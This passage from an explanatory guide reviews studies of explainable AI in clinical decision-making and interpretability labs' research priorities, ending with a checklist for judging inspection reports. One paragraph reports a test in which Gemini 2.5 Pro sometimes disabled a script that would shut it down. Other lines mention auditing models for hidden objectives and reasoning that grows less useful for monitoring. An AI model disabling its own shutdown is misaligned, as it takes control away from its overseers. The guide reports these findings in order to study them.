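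"Evaluating Explainable AI" (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behavior on text and tables of data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables but not clearly with text. Explanations based on similar examples helped people predict how altered inputs would change the model's output. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped, so a urologist's approval of a tool's highlights is weak evidence that the highlights are useful.

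Predicting a model's output is different from making good decisions with its help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations didn't make them more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did, but made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

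Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness among clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from deliberately biased models, and half also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the AI.

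| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps were meant to help clinicians notice when a model was relying on the wrong thing, but the 2.3-point improvement on biased predictions was too small to distinguish from chance. Highlighted words may be easier to check than image heatmaps, but this result is still a reason not to rely on highlights as a safeguard.

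Clinicians' average accuracy can rise even when highlights make them miss more of a model's errors. Suppose a margin classifier is right on 95% of reports. With the label alone, clinicians accept 90% of its correct labels and catch 60% of its errors. With highlights, they accept 95% of the correct labels but catch only 40% of the errors. Their overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to 92.3%, even though they now miss a third of the errors they used to catch. A hospital should therefore include enough wrong predictions in its trial to measure the two rates separately.

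People can also do the kind of investigation that AuditBench gives to an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, which is one reason to use agents.

### Usefulness now, or understanding first?

Results like these have changed what two leading laboratories work on. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that its team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges methods by how well they do on a concrete task, and tries the simplest ones first.

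The team's main argument comes from its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. It isn't clear how useful a somewhat smaller reconstruction error is, and the team says it learned far more from tasks like the jailbreak test described earlier, where an ordinary linear probe did better than the autoencoders.

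Simple methods can also be enough to explain behaviour, without examining a model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction to prioritise. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

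Anthropic's team has also moved towards practical work, partly because it expects models' written reasoning to become less useful as evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a baseline that now outperforms tools that read activations may later do worse than them, and those tools will need to be ready by then.

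The case for basic research is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that asking for a practical payoff steers people away from important science, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples of people who couldn't have predicted the effects of their work. Google DeepMind partly agrees. It describes an Anthropic project that spent a month or two exploring what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" character before finding a direction worth testing, and concedes that setting a task at the start might have led nowhere. But it still wants exploratory work to end in a testable prediction. Lindsey also keeps basic science among the team's priorities.

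Much of this disagreement is about how to use research time. For a hospital choosing a tool this year, the pragmatic standard is clearly better. If sorting the errors by site reveals the template problem in ten minutes, a sparse autoencoder that takes a week to find it isn't worth using, however interesting its features are. But a laboratory deciding what to build for 2028 has good reason to keep working on methods that perform worse than simple baselines today.

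### A checklist for reading an inspection report

An inspection report might come from a supplier, a consultant or a colleague. These questions apply to all of them:

1. **Which model did they inspect?** Look for the exact version, the tokenizer and the layer. A finding about the base model or an earlier fine-tuned version may not hold for the one in use.
2. **What would prove the finding wrong?** "The model understands margins" is too vague to test. "Changing the template moves the prediction by less than 1%" can be checked in an hour.
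3. **Has the tool found a known fault in a similar model?** Success on film reviews or on a different architecture counts for little. Check how obvious the fault was.
4. **What did the tool return when there was nothing to find?** There should be a result from random weights, shuffled labels or the unmodified base model, with the same settings.
5. **What did the simple method find?** Expect a comparison with edited inputs, errors sorted by group or a direct question to the model.
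6. **How many things did they try?** One striking feature out of 16,384 needs confirming on new text. If an agent made ten guesses, ask for all ten.
7. **Who judged the results, and what did they know?** A judge who knows the answer will tend to see it. In the urologist's review of outlying reports, for example, there was no comparison with ordinary ones.
8. **Did anyone change the model or its input to test the explanation?** If so, look for the size of the effect and the effect of a random change.
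9. **Did users catch more of the model's errors?** Satisfaction ratings and average accuracy don't answer this.
10. **What should the reader do differently?** If the finding wouldn't change the training data, the model or the way staff use it, the remaining checks may not be worth paying for.
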